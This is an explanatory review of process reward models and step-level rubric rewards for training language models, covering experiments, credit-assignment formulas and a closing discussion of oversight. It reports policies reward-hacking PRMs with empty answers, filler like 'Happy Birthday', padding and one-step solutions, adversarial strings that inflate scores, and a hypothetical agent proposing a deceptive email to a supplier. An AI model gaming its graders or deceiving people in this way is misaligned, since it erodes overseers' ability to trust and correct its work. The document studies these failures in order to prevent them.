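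To find out how much of the Skywork reward came from style, the team rephrased the trained policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training and 0.472 after rephrasing. The share of the gain that disappeared was therefore

(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 = 43%

The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but accuracy was so low that little of it can reflect better mathematics. Rephrasing ordinary solutions had changed the larger Skywork PRM's scores by only 0.02 on average. A PRM can therefore appear insensitive to style in a fixed test and still give higher scores to some style that a policy finds during training, although the PRMs' difference in size makes this comparison inexact.

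Tiwari and colleagues also searched directly for strings of tokens that raise the scores of flawed solutions. The search worked very well on the small Skywork PRM, slightly on the larger one, and not at all on Qwen.

The training experiment covers only one small policy and two PRMs, on problems so hard that the policy almost never solved them. When every rollout in a group is wrong, GRPO can only reinforce the wrong solution that the PRM scores highest. On easier problems, training on PRM scores alone can improve a policy before making it worse.

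### How combining step scores creates incentives

A policy's incentives depend on both the step scores and how the training algorithm combines them. The table compares three ways of combining them when every good step scores 0.9 and a bad step scores 0.1.

| Rule | Three good steps | Ten good steps | Nine good steps and one bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.7 | 9.0 | 8.2 |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
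| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If the reward is the sum of the step scores, a long solution containing an error can receive three times the reward of a short, flawless one, so the policy can gain by adding steps. Using the minimum step score instead removes that incentive, and a single bad step then determines the reward.

Reinforcement learning normally credits each step with the sum of its own reward and all later rewards. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that this is the main reason PRM training collapses. Their PRM gives wrong steps negative scores. Suppose a solution has two sensible opening steps and then a mistake, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and −0.6. The summed credits are 1.1, 0.2 and −0.6, so training reinforces the opening and discourages the attempt to finish. In their experiments, the policy learned to write about how it would solve the problem without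 solving it.

Their alternative credits every step up to the worst one with the worst score and gives later steps nothing. All three steps in the example get −0.6, much as an answer check would penalise the whole solution. To implement this, a program reweights the scores before the usual sum:

r*_i = r_i · exp(−r_i / T) / Σ exp(−r_j / T)

When T is small, almost all the weight goes to the lowest score, so the sum is close to the minimum. The rest of the training code stays the same.

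Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems from MATH. With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average score on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5 to about 30. With the minimum, training was stable for more than 200 steps and reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 as an answer check in about 30% of the training steps. The best policy averaged 48.3 on the five tests, the same as with an answer check. (The paper gives 49.3, but its five scores average 48.3.)

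Using the minimum step score delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. At about training step 270, the policy started to write things like "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing. The PRM reads from left to right, so its score for a harmless first line cannot reflect that no solution follows. The minimum may also encourage short answers. In the example above, stopping before the mistake raises the minimum from −0.6 to 0.8. If each step has a 95% chance of a high score, a ten-step answer has only a 60% chance of avoiding a low one, compared with 95% for a one-step answer. The Qwen run in *Reward Under Attack* used the minimum and still ended in an empty answer.

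Another failure came from the baseline that training subtracts from the rewards. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted it once per step, solutions with more steps lost more reward, so the policy learned to write its whole solution as one long step. Calculating the baseline per token fixed this.

They recommend adding an answer check for a small share of the problems. Using known answers for 10% of them raised the average to 53.3. Most of that five-point gain came from one 40-question test, on which the policy got nine more questions right. With two other base models, however, combining the two rewards also worked better than using either alone, by 2 to 3 points.

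*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* used the same training method to compare PRMs that differed mainly in their labels. With a PRM trained on human labels, a Qwen2.5-7B policy collapsed at around iteration 30 and began to produce empty or very short answers, which still scored about 0.65. With the unsupervised PRM, the policy lasted until about iteration 100 and then failed more mildly, writing one correct opening step and stopping. For example, when asked for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote only that 2n − 7 must be 3 or −3, and scored 0.99.

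A third PRM helps explain the difference. It learned from the unsupervised PRM's labels, but through the same supervised training as the PRM with human labels. With this PRM, the policy wrote a complete solution in a single long step instead of an empty answer, so the labels seem to matter more than the training method. A one-step solution can be correct, but it gets only one score, so the PRM acts as an outcome reward model and no longer shows where an error is.

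Reward hacking may not be inevitable, as Cheng and colleagues had suggested. Two policies specialised in mathematics completed all 532 iterations with the unsupervised PRM and showed no sign of it. Cheng and colleagues' remedy, adding answer checks for 10% of the problems, was less reliable here. It did not prevent hacking in any of the three policies trained with the human-labelled PRM, and in one run hacking started earlier with the checks than without them.

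### Where does a step begin and end?

A policy can write its solution as one step only because it controls where steps end, and developers have no agreed definition of a step to enforce. *TRACES* (2026) describes four approaches: splitting by tokens or sentences, splitting at delimiters such as blank lines, placing boundaries dynamically, and asking a model to divide the finished text. Splitting at delimiters seems to be the most common, but delimiters only reflect the text's layout. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* warns that a PRM can penalise valid reasoning just because a boundary falls in the middle of a thought.

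Where a solution is divided into steps hardly matters for some uses. The PRM that Luo and colleagues trained on arbitrarily divided solutions was still useful. The divisions matter more when a PRM is used to train a policy, because they affect the reward and the policy can move them.

Better ways to split the text into steps may not be enough, either. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes attempts to train with step rewards, using sentences, line breaks and explicit tags to mark the steps. The rewards came from LLM judges, checks on intermediate values and measures of the model's uncertainty. None gave a useful signal for any of the three model sizes on either of the two datasets. Rewards that seemed plausible for linear algebra differed greatly from those for logical inference, so each task would have needed its own reward design.

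### Reasoning that corrects itself

Models that write long chains of thought often go back and correct a mistake, but most PRM training data either stops at the first error or labels every step after it as wrong. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) points out that this approach assumes a solution is correct only if every step is correct, which is true only for reasoning that never backtracks.

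Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, measured the effect on three open PRMs. They used two sets of solutions that all had the right final answer, one with every step correct and one with an error that was later repaired. The table shows how often each PRM correctly accepted the solutions.

| PRM | No errors | Error made and repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
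| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

Suppose a solution to the egg problem reads "3 × 12 = 38. No, 3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 4 = 32." With correct step scores of 0, 1 and 1, the product and the minimum are both 0, the same as for a solution that never recovers. Under the minimum rule of Cheng and colleagues, the correction would get no credit because it comes after the worst step. A policy could then learn to avoid tentative attempts, even when they help it find the answer. Using the last step's score avoids this problem but also ignores uncorrected errors.

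Yang and colleagues instead changed the labels, prompting a reasoning model to mark a step wrong if it builds on an earlier error and right if it corrects the error or starts a sound new approach. The resulting 7-billion-parameter PRM had an F1 score of 82.8 for judging individual steps, compared with 76.8 for the next best. When choosing among 64 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, it picked one with the right answer 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8%. The second result is stronger evidence because the step labels in the first test presumably followed the new rules, which would put the older PRMs at a disadvantage.

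According to *GPRM*, a process reward model that judges steps one after another can mistake a useful detour for the first error, even though later steps use and confirm the detour.

### Outside mathematics

Most PRMs are trained on mathematics and may judge steps less reliably in other subjects. *ContextPRM* (2025) reports that earlier PRMs struggled outside mathematics because they had learned signs of correctness specific to that field. It trains a PRM to judge whether each step follows coherently from the context, and reports better results in other subjects. But coherence is a weaker standard than correctness, because a coherent argument can start from a false premise.

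Transfer to closely related fields seems to work better. Lightman and colleagues' PRM helped with chemistry and physics exams, and in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025), PRMs trained on mathematics were about as good at selecting computer programs as PRMs trained on code. They improved results on code benchmarks by 4% on average. In the same paper, the two kinds of PRM selected answers with similar patterns, and answers in which the model rethinks its approach got higher scores. Part of what transfers may therefore be a preference for a style of writing, which is useful as long as that style correlates with correct answers.

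### Stress tests and what they can certify

A developer can look for some of these faults before training a policy. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) altered 4,687 mathematics solutions in ways meant to leave their correctness unchanged. They added redundant steps, reordered independent steps, or inserted words such as "clearly".

The five PRMs tested had different weaknesses. Redundant steps raised the Qwen PRM's score by more than 10% in 47.6% of solutions. Reordering affected Math-Shepherd most, cutting the correlation between its scores and correctness from 0.38 to 0.23. Confident wording had little effect on any of them. A prompted Llama-3-8B judge was much more stable than most of the PRMs, although its correlation with correctness was only 0.34 to begin with.

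Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, looked for a more serious failure, in which an edit makes a right answer wrong but raises the score. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on 107 correct GSM8K solutions. They found 44 such edits when they scored each solution by the average of its step scores, and one when they used the minimum. The worst of the 44 raised the score by 0.294.

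Nearly all the damage came from padding. If a solution has k steps with an average score r, adding m steps with an average score u changes the overall average by

(u − r) · m / (k + m)

For example, a four-step solution with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has an average of 0.7. Adding four steps that "verify" the result and score 0.95 each raises the average to 0.825, while the minimum stays at 0.1. In a control experiment, harmless filler also raised the score, but corrupting the solution without padding it never did.

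The minimum offered less protection on harder problems. With 82 solutions from MATH-500, Shihab and Afrin found that using the minimum instead of the average reduced the number of harmful edits only from 41 to 19, but reduced the largest gain from 0.232 to 0.020. The effect also depends on the PRM. Hundreds of edits raised the score from one RLHFlow PRM, but never by more than 0.005.

They then tried to repair the Qwen PRM by training it on the edits they had found. A new search found harmful edits for 8 of 54 unseen problems before the repair and for 2 to 4 afterwards, depending on the run. The largest gain fell from 0.333 to about 0.2, so a serious weakness remained. Random attacks were as useful for the repair as those from their more elaborate search. Nobody trained a policy against the repaired PRM, so it is unclear whether the repair would make it harder for a policy to exploit.

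Shihab and Afrin also asked what a developer can certify after such a repair. They sorted the edits into 25 cells, covering five kinds of edit at five strengths. Suppose the developer has proved that no edit in a fraction ρ of the cells can gain more than ε, and that no edit in the remaining cells can gain more than U. Then, taking the largest possible gain in each cell,

average over all cells ≤ ρε + (1 − ρ)U

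If 24 of 25 cells are limited to 0.02 and U is 0.9, the average is at most 0.055. But the worst edit can still gain 0.9, and reinforcement learning would tend to push a policy towards it. In a simulation with 576 cells, repairing 96% of them left the worst case 62% as bad as the original.

A guarantee about the worst case needs more information:

largest gain ≤ ε + L · r

Here ε limits the gain of every edit that the developer has checked, r is the greatest distance from any possible edit to the nearest checked one, and L is the most that the gain can change per unit of distance. Nobody has established L or r for edits written in ordinary language. Shihab and Afrin illustrated the formula with rough estimates from their own data. With ε = 0.02, L = 0.46 and r = 1, the bound was 0.48, which is higher than the largest gain they had found on those problems. It fell to 0.02 only when they counted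 all 25 cells as checked, which treats every edit within a cell as equivalent. Even ε is an estimate, because a search can miss an exploit that exists in a cell.

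## Can a judge with a rubric grade the steps?

A rubric judge can grade almost any property of an answer, but it gives the policy one score for good and bad steps alike. A process reward model (PRM) scores every step, but without written criteria. Several recent systems aim to combine the strengths of both by applying written criteria to individual steps. Xie and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of what this adds. They trained one policy with a rubric reward for each step and another with a single rubric reward for the whole solution, using the same rubrics and judge.

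### From verdicts to step rewards

Their method, *Step-wise Rubrics as Rewards* (SRaR), starts from the first section's finding that 18.2% of the steps in right-answer solutions were wrong and 49.9% of the steps in wrong-answer solutions were correct. The second figure is probably too high, because the prompt told the judge to assume that all earlier steps were correct, so a step that followed validly from a mistake counted as correct. For the same reason, the first figure may be too low.

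SRaR needs a rubric for every problem. GPT-5 writes several solutions, a program sorts them by whether the final answer is right, and GPT-5 compares the two groups to write a rubric, usually with seven or eight items. Gunjal and colleagues noted that pitfalls are difficult to predict. This method should help, because the pitfalls in the rubric can describe mistakes that a model has actually made. But GPT-5 made those mistakes, and a weaker policy may make others.

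Three types of item affect the step rewards, and one of the problems has examples of each. It gives x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4 and asks for xy + 1/(xy). A *suggest* item describes a step that a standard solution needs, such as multiplying the two equations to get 12. A *pitfall* item describes a mistake, such as forgetting the 2 that appears when you expand the product. A *bonus* item describes an optional insight, such as finding the answer without solving for x or y.

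Training then works as follows:

1. The policy writes its solution under numbered step headings.
2. The judge decides whether the solution satisfies each item and names the step to which the item applies.
3. A program turns the verdicts into points. The suggest items share 0.8 points, the bonus items share 1 point, and the pitfalls share a penalty of 1 point. The program adds up the points for each step.
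4. For each step number, the program compares the points across all rollouts of the problem, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.
5. It adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage from the final answer.

A token in step k therefore gets

advantage = (answer reward − mean) / standard deviation + (points for step k − mean for step k) / standard deviation for step k

The answer reward also includes a small component for keeping to the required format.

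### The egg problem again

Suppose the rubric for the egg problem has two suggest items, "correctly finds the number of eggs in three boxes" and "correctly subtracts the four broken eggs", and one pitfall, "makes an arithmetic error". Each suggest item is worth 0.4 points, and the pitfall deducts 1 point. The judge can assign each item to only one step, so it assigns the pitfall in Solution A to the first of the two errors.

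| Step | Points | Rubric term | Outcome advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "3 × 12 = 38" | −1 | −1.41 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| A, "38 − 4 = 32" | 0 | +0.34 | +0.71 | +1.05 |
| B, "3 × 12 = 36" | 0.4 | +0.71 | −1.41 | −0.71 |
| B, "36 − 4 = 31" | −1 | −1.36 | −1.41 | −2.77 |
| C, "3 × 12 = 36" | 0.4 | +0.71 | +0.71 | +1.41 |
| C, "36 − 4 = 32" | 0.4 | +1.02 | +0.71 | +1.73 |

Training now discourages A's false first line, which an answer check would have reinforced. B's correct first line is penalized half as much as it would be under an answer check, but still as much as A's false first line. A's false second line gets more credit than it would under an answer check, because the only pitfall is already assigned to step 1. A separate pitfall for each calculation would fix this, if the rubric's author thought to include one.

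Another difficulty is that the program compares steps by their number, so it may compare different kinds of work. For example, step 1 may restate the question in one rollout and do the multiplication in another.

### What the policy gained

Xie and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models for 200 steps on about 16,500 mathematics problems with known answers, using GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. They trained the answer-check policy with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests.

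| Reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.4 | 54.6 |
| Answer check | 67.3 | 72.3 |
| Rubric, one score per solution | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| Rubric, scores for each step (SRaR) | 72.5 | 75.8 |

Assigning the verdicts to steps helped more than adding the rubric. With the smaller model, the gain over a single rubric score was 13.4 points on the hardest fifth of OlympiadBench and 0.7 points on the easiest fifth. Xie and colleagues argue that step rewards help most when solutions have many steps. The larger model's results fit this explanation less well, because that model gained 6.6 points on Minerva Math, which has the shortest solutions, and less than one point on each of four other tests.

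The benefit was small for computer code. SRaR beat the single rubric score by 0.2 to 1.5 points on four tests, but it scored slightly below the answer check on one of them.

Some evidence also suggests that SRaR's policy reasons better. It solved 14 of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME, and a separate judge found no wrong step in any of the 14 solutions. The policy with a single rubric score solved 12, and 10 of those solutions had no wrong step. These differences are only a few problems.

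The largest change was in *looping*, where a policy keeps revising its work without settling on an answer. Xie and colleagues counted a solution as looping if it contained more than 20 self-correction phrases, restarted from step 1, repeated a step heading, or duplicated more than a tenth of its paragraphs. They measured this on 32 solutions to each AIME problem.

| Policy (Qwen3-8B) | Looping | Accuracy when looping | Accuracy otherwise | Self-correction phrases per solution |
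|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 56.8% | 25.9% | 16.1% | 0.9 |
| One rubric score | 48.1% | 24.2% | 53.4% | 25.4 |
| SRaR | 26.5% | 42.5% | 52.8% | 14.8 |

The two trained policies were about equally accurate when they didn't loop. SRaR's lead on this test therefore seems to come from looping less often and from reaching the right answer more often when it does loop. Some of the other policy's loops continued until they hit the length limit, so a higher limit might narrow the gap.

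Xie and colleagues regard the loops as reward hacking, because a rubric score can reward visible effort such as rechecking a result. This explanation is plausible but unproven. The untrained policy looped even more often by this definition, though it rarely used self-correction phrases. The comparison also lacks a policy trained on answers alone, which matters because DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to recheck its work from that kind of training.

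### Can a policy still game the rubric?

Keeping the rubric and outcome terms separate protects the outcome term, because errors in the rubric scores never enter the baseline for the final answer. Xie and colleagues claim that this also prevents any rollout from raising its overall advantage by gaming the rubric. But the overall advantage includes the rubric term, which normalisation puts on the same scale as the outcome term, so gaming the rubric could still raise it.

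Suppose four of eight rollouts have the right answer, so the outcome advantage is +1 for those four and −1 for the others. The judge then wrongly gives one of the incorrect rollouts a bonus item in step 2, where all eight would otherwise have the same points. The rubric term for that step is +2.65, which brings the step's total advantage to +1.65. Step 2 in a rollout with the right answer gets a total of +0.62, so training would reinforce the wrongly credited step more strongly.

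The ablations also suggest that the separation matters less than the claim implies. When Xie and colleagues merged the two rewards before assigning them to steps, the average score fell only from 72.5 to 72.1. When they removed the normalisation across rollouts, it fell to 56.8. Without the normalisation, the policy learned to write its whole solution as one step of more than 4,000 tokens, which received all the rubric's points. Policies trained on PRM scores also learned to write their solutions as one step in the previous section's experiments.

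Normalisation prevents this collapse because an item that every rollout satisfies no longer adds to the reward. However, a bad habit still increases the reward while only some rollouts show it. Once they all show it, that increase disappears, but the rubric provides no signal that would remove the habit.

How often such errors occur depends on the judge. Two of the researchers graded 664 items themselves and agreed with the judge on 89.3% of the verdicts and 80.7% of the steps. These items came from all stages of training, so the overall agreement rates can't show whether undeserved credit became more common later. A more direct test would be to have stronger judges recheck newly earned credit as training proceeds, as Mahmoud and colleagues did for rubrics that grade whole answers.

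SRaR doesn't seem to need a strong judge to improve accuracy. With Qwen3-4B as the judge, the policy averaged 71.0, still two points above the policy with a single rubric score. Each type of item also worked on its own. With only pitfalls, for example, SRaR averaged 72.0, compared with 67.7 when the same pitfalls produced one score per solution.

### Criteria that fit the step

SRaR's rubric belongs to a problem, and the judge works out where each item applies. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FaithMed*, instead choose the criteria according to what the step does. Their policy answers medical questions by searching for evidence, and the criteria follow the five stages of evidence-based medicine:

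- The first step has to ask a clear clinical question.
- A search has to acquire relevant evidence.
- A step that follows a successful search has to appraise the evidence and apply it to the patient.
- The final answer has to assess the reasoning and the decision.

A step can belong to more than one stage. Clinicians helped design 26 initial criteria, and a judge applied them to 300 sample solutions. A language model then merged criteria whose verdicts were closely correlated and rewrote those that rarely applied. The procedure also removed criteria that nearly every solution passed or nearly every solution failed. A medical expert reviewed the remaining 15.

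FaithMed compares each step with others that the policy wrote after seeing similar evidence. This avoids SRaR's problem of comparing steps that merely have the same step number. FaithMed also weights the step term at only 0.05, compared with 1 for the outcome advantage.

The team tested the same process criteria as a reward for the whole rollout and for each step. The table shows average accuracy on seven medical tests. Some policies first learned to imitate solutions by DeepSeek-R1.

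| Policy | Final answer only | Plus process score for the whole rollout | Plus process score for each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.0 | 41.5 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.5 | 56.8 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, after imitation | 46.0 | 43.8 | 47.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, after imitation | 57.4 | 57.1 | 59.5 |

The process criteria hardly helped, and sometimes hurt, until the algorithm credited them to individual steps. This agrees with the SRaR results and with what Huang and colleagues found for search agents. But for policies that had already learned from a stronger model, the gain over answer rewards was only one or two points. When the 4-billion-parameter model had not learned from a stronger model first, about half of its gain came from one test of medical calculations, and its score on a test of health questions fell by 2.6 points.

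A fixed set of stages suits medicine, but other tasks may need criteria that nobody has listed in advance. *Dynamic and Generalizable Process Reward Modeling* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes DG-PRM, which collects criteria automatically. A judge compares better and worse answers and describes the differences as criteria. A program then groups similar criteria into a tree, with broad criteria above more specific ones. To grade a step, a language model analyses it under the relevant broad criteria, and the program picks the specific criteria whose wording is closest to that analysis. The grader also sees the scores of several earlier steps.

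DG-PRM prefers one step to another only if the first scores at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one, a relation called *Pareto dominance*. A step that scores 4 for accuracy and 3 for clarity dominates one that scores 3 for both. If one step scores 4 and 2 and the other scores 3 and 5, neither dominates. The method therefore doesn't need weights to combine the scores, but it gets no preference from pairs like the second.

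*HaPRL* (2026) takes the opposite approach for agents that search images. Its judge always scores the same five qualities, including how well the evidence supports the answer and how well the agent uses its tools, but the weights depend on the task. Evidence counts for 40% of the score in questions about text in an image and 30% in a general search. A program calculates the total, so an arithmetic mistake in the judge's reply can't change the reward.

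### One question for every step

In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reduce the rubric to one question: did this step make progress towards completing the task? Their method, DM-PRM, sends the question to Jev 1.13, a commercial model that outputs probabilities for yes/no questions rather than text. They didn't train Jev on step labels, though they don't know what data its developer used.

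The question is less simple than it sounds. For household tasks, its text also lists what counts as progress, such as opening a place that could hold a needed object, and what doesn't, such as repeating an earlier step. It is effectively a short rubric with a single verdict. A program compares the probability p for each step with those for all steps in the group:

advantage = usual advantage + w × (p − mean) / max(standard deviation, 0.1)

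Fan and colleagues tested this on ALFWorld, where an agent does household tasks in a text-based world, and on WebShop, where it buys products from a simulated shop. The policy was a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. One of the baselines, GraphGPO, already assigns credit to individual steps using situations that recur across rollouts.

| Method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
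|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0% | 92.9% | 72.2% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% | 88.3% | 73.8% |
| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | 94.0% | 93.6% | 75.9% |

The gain was largest where the original method had no step signal. At the start of training, every rollout failed in 9 of 16 groups on ALFWorld and 14 of 16 on WebShop. The outcome provides no information about the task in those groups, but the question can still distinguish picking up a needed potato from an action that does nothing. Most WebShop test goals also appeared in training, but on those that did not, DM-PRM raised GRPO's success rate from 69.2% to 77.0%.

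Fan and colleagues also replaced Jev with a fixed rule that gave a score of 1 to any valid action that had an effect and did not repeat an earlier step. The policy learned to look around and check what it was carrying, which satisfied the rule but did not help with the task. After 60 rounds of training, it succeeded in 11.4% of familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for GRPO alone and 72.1% for DM-PRM. The fixed rule was therefore much easier to exploit than a judgment of whether each action served the task.

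Even reasonable step scores can produce a worse policy if training compares different kinds of steps with each other. An untrained WebShop agent usually buys the wrong product, so purchases averaged 0.08, while searches averaged 0.46. When Fan and colleagues compared every step with all the others, the policy learned to browse instead of buying. Within three rounds, purchases fell from 39 to 23 per 128 attempts. They fixed this by comparing purchases only with other purchases and searches only with other searches.

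*EG-GRPO* (2026) addresses a related problem for search agents. It credits each piece of evidence only when the agent first finds it, so repeating a search gets no credit. It then compares steps taken when the agents had already found the same evidence, an approach similar to FaithMed's.

Jev's input also includes the outcome of each attempt, so its scores could simply repeat that outcome. An analysis of the first 25 of 150 rounds in one ALFWorld run suggests that they mostly don't. The kind of action explained 39% of the variation in scores, and the outcome explained 7%. On WebShop, however, the question includes an instruction to use the outcome when judging earlier steps, so the scores are less independent of the outcome there.

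### Checking logic and evidence

A search agent's reasoning can be logical but unsupported by the documents the agent found. *PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) found that using a mathematics PRM to choose among more candidate answers often made the results worse, because the PRM gave plausible claims high scores whether or not the documents supported them.

Their alternative uses QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, as a judge that marks each step good or bad against six criteria and gives a reason. The criteria include whether the agent confuses two people, whether the documents support its claims, and whether it tries a new search after one fails. Because a new search can repair an earlier failure, the judge also labels the steps after the first error. An 8-billion-parameter PRM then trains on about 110,000 steps to write its own reasons and labels.

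A program explores several next steps at each point and ranks them by a combination of final-answer quality and the PRM's score. The policy then learns to prefer the better step in each pair through *direct preference optimisation* rather than reinforcement learning.

To isolate the effect of the verdicts, Kim and colleagues trained another policy on pairs from the same searches but ranked them by final-answer quality alone. The PRM's verdicts raised the average share of exactly correct answers on five tests from 32.7% to 34.5% when they had a weight of 0.3, but with a weight of 0.5 the policy did worse than with no verdicts. Among correct answers, the verdicts reduced the share with a flawed earlier step from 40.3% to 26.8%. This second result is weaker than it looks, because the same judge found the flaws using the same criteria as in training.

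The quality of the labels varied by type of step. Claude Opus 4.7 graded 500 steps by the same criteria and agreed with QwQ-32B on 91% of answers and 77% of searches, but on only 56% of steps that contained reasoning alone. After correcting for chance, agreement on the reasoning-only steps was 0.12, where 1 is perfect. These steps make up only 0.5% of the training labels, so the PRM mostly learned to judge searches and answers.

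### Keeping the verdict on the whole answer

Some systems combine the two designs without having the judge grade separate steps. Grad2Reward, for example, derives credit for individual tokens from the judge's single verdict on an answer. A policy can't exploit step boundaries if the reward doesn't use them, but an error in the verdict affects the credit for every token.

DeepSeekMath-V2, from November 2025, deals with mathematical proofs, which may have no final answer to check. A verifier grades the whole proof against a rubric and lists its faults. If the verifier only had to give the right mark, it could fail a bad proof for invented reasons, so a second check tests whether the listed faults are real. This check addresses the weakness seen in the STEP-GRM experiments, where a grader's verdicts improved while its assessments got worse, but it can't find faults that the verifier missed.

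### What step grading loses and what it costs

Grading steps loses one of the main strengths of a rubric, its ability to catch omissions. If a solution leaves out a necessary step, SRaR's judge has no step to assign the rubric item to, so the item earns no points but no token is penalised either. In mathematics, checking the final answer often makes up for this. No such check would penalise a reply to someone with chest pain for leaving out the advice to call an ambulance, so a developer would still need a score for the whole reply.

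A rubric also gives no credit for a correct step that its items don't mention and no penalty for an error they don't cover. A PRM trained to judge correctness could in principle catch that error. But a developer can see which item and step produced an SRaR reward and correct the item, while a PRM that returns only a number gives no such explanation.

The cost depends mainly on how many verdicts the grader gives in one call.

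| System | What one call covers | Number of calls |
|---|---|---|
| SRaR | All rubric items for one solution | 1,024 per training step |
| FaithMed | The relevant criteria for one step | 256 per training step, times the number of steps in a rollout |
| DM-PRM | Up to 24 steps | Up to 384 per training step on ALFWorld |
| PRO-Step | All steps of one solution | 31,728 before training, then its own PRM |

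SRaR needs no more calls than a judge that grades the whole rubric at once, because its judge names the reasoning step in the same reply as the grades. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend a separate call for each criterion, which would raise the total to roughly 7,700 calls per training step, with about 7.5 criteria per rubric.

DM-PRM's calls are much cheaper because Jev returns only probabilities. Scoring a full ALFWorld run cost about $19 and took less than 2% of the training time. The run also finished sooner than GRPO's because the policy learned to complete tasks in fewer steps. In a separate comparison on finding errors, Claude Sonnet 5 cost between $10.70 and $27.20 per 1,000 tasks, while Jev cost between $0.06 and $0.73. Fan and colleagues compared only price and speed in that test, so the figures don't show how much less accurate Jev is.

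## Does rewarding reasoning steps make a model easier or harder to oversee?

Rewarding reasoning steps changes the text that people read to learn what a model is doing. Some researchers see this as a safety benefit, because training can teach a model to reason in ways that people understand and approve. Others see it as a risk, because a model rewarded for its reasoning may write reasoning that no longer shows how it reached its decision.

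### The safety case for grading steps

In 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, which was building the research assistant Elicit, argued for *process-based* systems, which split a task into steps that people can understand and directly supervise each one. Developers train an *outcome-based* system, by contrast, as a whole on its final results. Stuhlmüller and Byun credit most of the ideas to Paul Christiano and to Jonathan Uesato, the lead author of the 2022 mathematics study.

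One argument for rewarding reasoning steps is that many important tasks have no outcome to train on. Nobody can wait decades to learn whether a forecast about a vaccine was right. Outcomes are plentiful for tasks such as keeping people watching videos or persuading them in short conversations, so training on outcomes alone would improve AI at these tasks much more than at long-range planning. But people can still judge a process without knowing the outcome. For example, to find out whether iron supplements would help someone, a system could search for papers, discard those with unsuitable participants or a high risk of bias, and summarise the rest. A person could check each of these steps.

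The other argument concerns reward hacking. Developers can't directly measure whether a system's actions are good for people in the long run, so they reward a measurable substitute. Ought expects that a capable enough system will eventually corrupt sensors or institutions if doing so raises that measure more easily than doing the task well. If people instead approve each step because they understand its role in the plan, the system gets no reward for tampering unless they approve that too.

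OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced the work of Lightman and colleagues, argues that rewarding each step should make a model's reasoning easier to interpret, because it trains the model to write a chain of thought that people endorse. Safer methods often reduce performance, a loss known as an *alignment tax*. Because the process reward model (PRM) picked more right answers than the outcome reward model, OpenAI described the tax as negative, at least in mathematics.

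The experiments support only part of this. The PRM chose among solutions from a fixed policy, so the result doesn't show that a policy trained on step rewards would write reasoning that people endorse. The trace errors that Uesato and colleagues measured are more direct evidence, but a PRM reward did no better on that measure than an outcome-based one. Even a flawless chain of thought may not be the reasoning that produced the answer.

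### Cost and lost capability

Stuhlmüller and Byun expected developers to feel strong pressure to train on outcomes. A developer can almost always improve a system on one metric by training all its parts together on it, but the parts then lose the separate meanings that people could check. They hoped a process-based system could reject changes that made its parts harder to understand. One reader of their post replied that developers would have little reason to build in such a rule, given the pressure to improve results. The reader thought lower costs were a better reason for hope, since many robots could share one general vision network, while an end-to-end system would need separate training for each use.

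Other replies questioned the benefits. If people don't know the best way to do a task, prescribing a process may limit a system to methods they already know. A complex process can also be hard to check. One reader thought they could predict how a system trained for a known outcome would fail better than they could predict how thousands of lines of human-written code would fail. On this view, developers should use their limited human supervision to define the outcome well.

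DeepSeek later trained R1-Zero on outcomes for similar reasons. But the mathematics results of Xie and colleagues show that step rewards don't always reduce capability.

### Approving an action before it happens

In the alignment literature, "process-based supervision" can also mean approving an agent's actions in advance instead of rewarding their results. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, examines a version of this idea from Holden Karnofsky. Since 2025 it has also had the name MONA, for *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*. The agent works in a cycle:

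1. It thinks in a closed environment, where it cannot contact people or send anything to the internet.
2. It proposes an action, such as sending an email.
3. In a small share of cases, a supervisor rates how sensible the proposal looks before anyone carries it out.
4. Training uses the rating to adjust only what the agent did since its last proposal.

The optimisation is "myopic" because the agent learns only to make its next proposal look good, but the supervisor can consider long-term effects when deciding whether to approve it, which makes the approval "non-myopic".

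Suppose an agent is asked to make a cheaper lidar, a laser sensor for cars. After five hours of thinking, it proposes emailing a supplier to falsely claim that a competitor has offered a lower price.

| Feedback | What the grader rates | Effect on the false email |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome supervision | The cost of the finished sensor | Training reinforces the lie if it lowers the cost |
| Step scores on the chain of thought | Each step of the agent's thinking | Depends on the standard, since a plan to lie can be logically valid |
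| Approval in foresight | The proposed email, before the agent sends it | Training discourages the lie if the supervisor recognises it |

Approval in foresight works even if nobody can read the model's five hours of thinking, and it does not directly reward the chain of thought.

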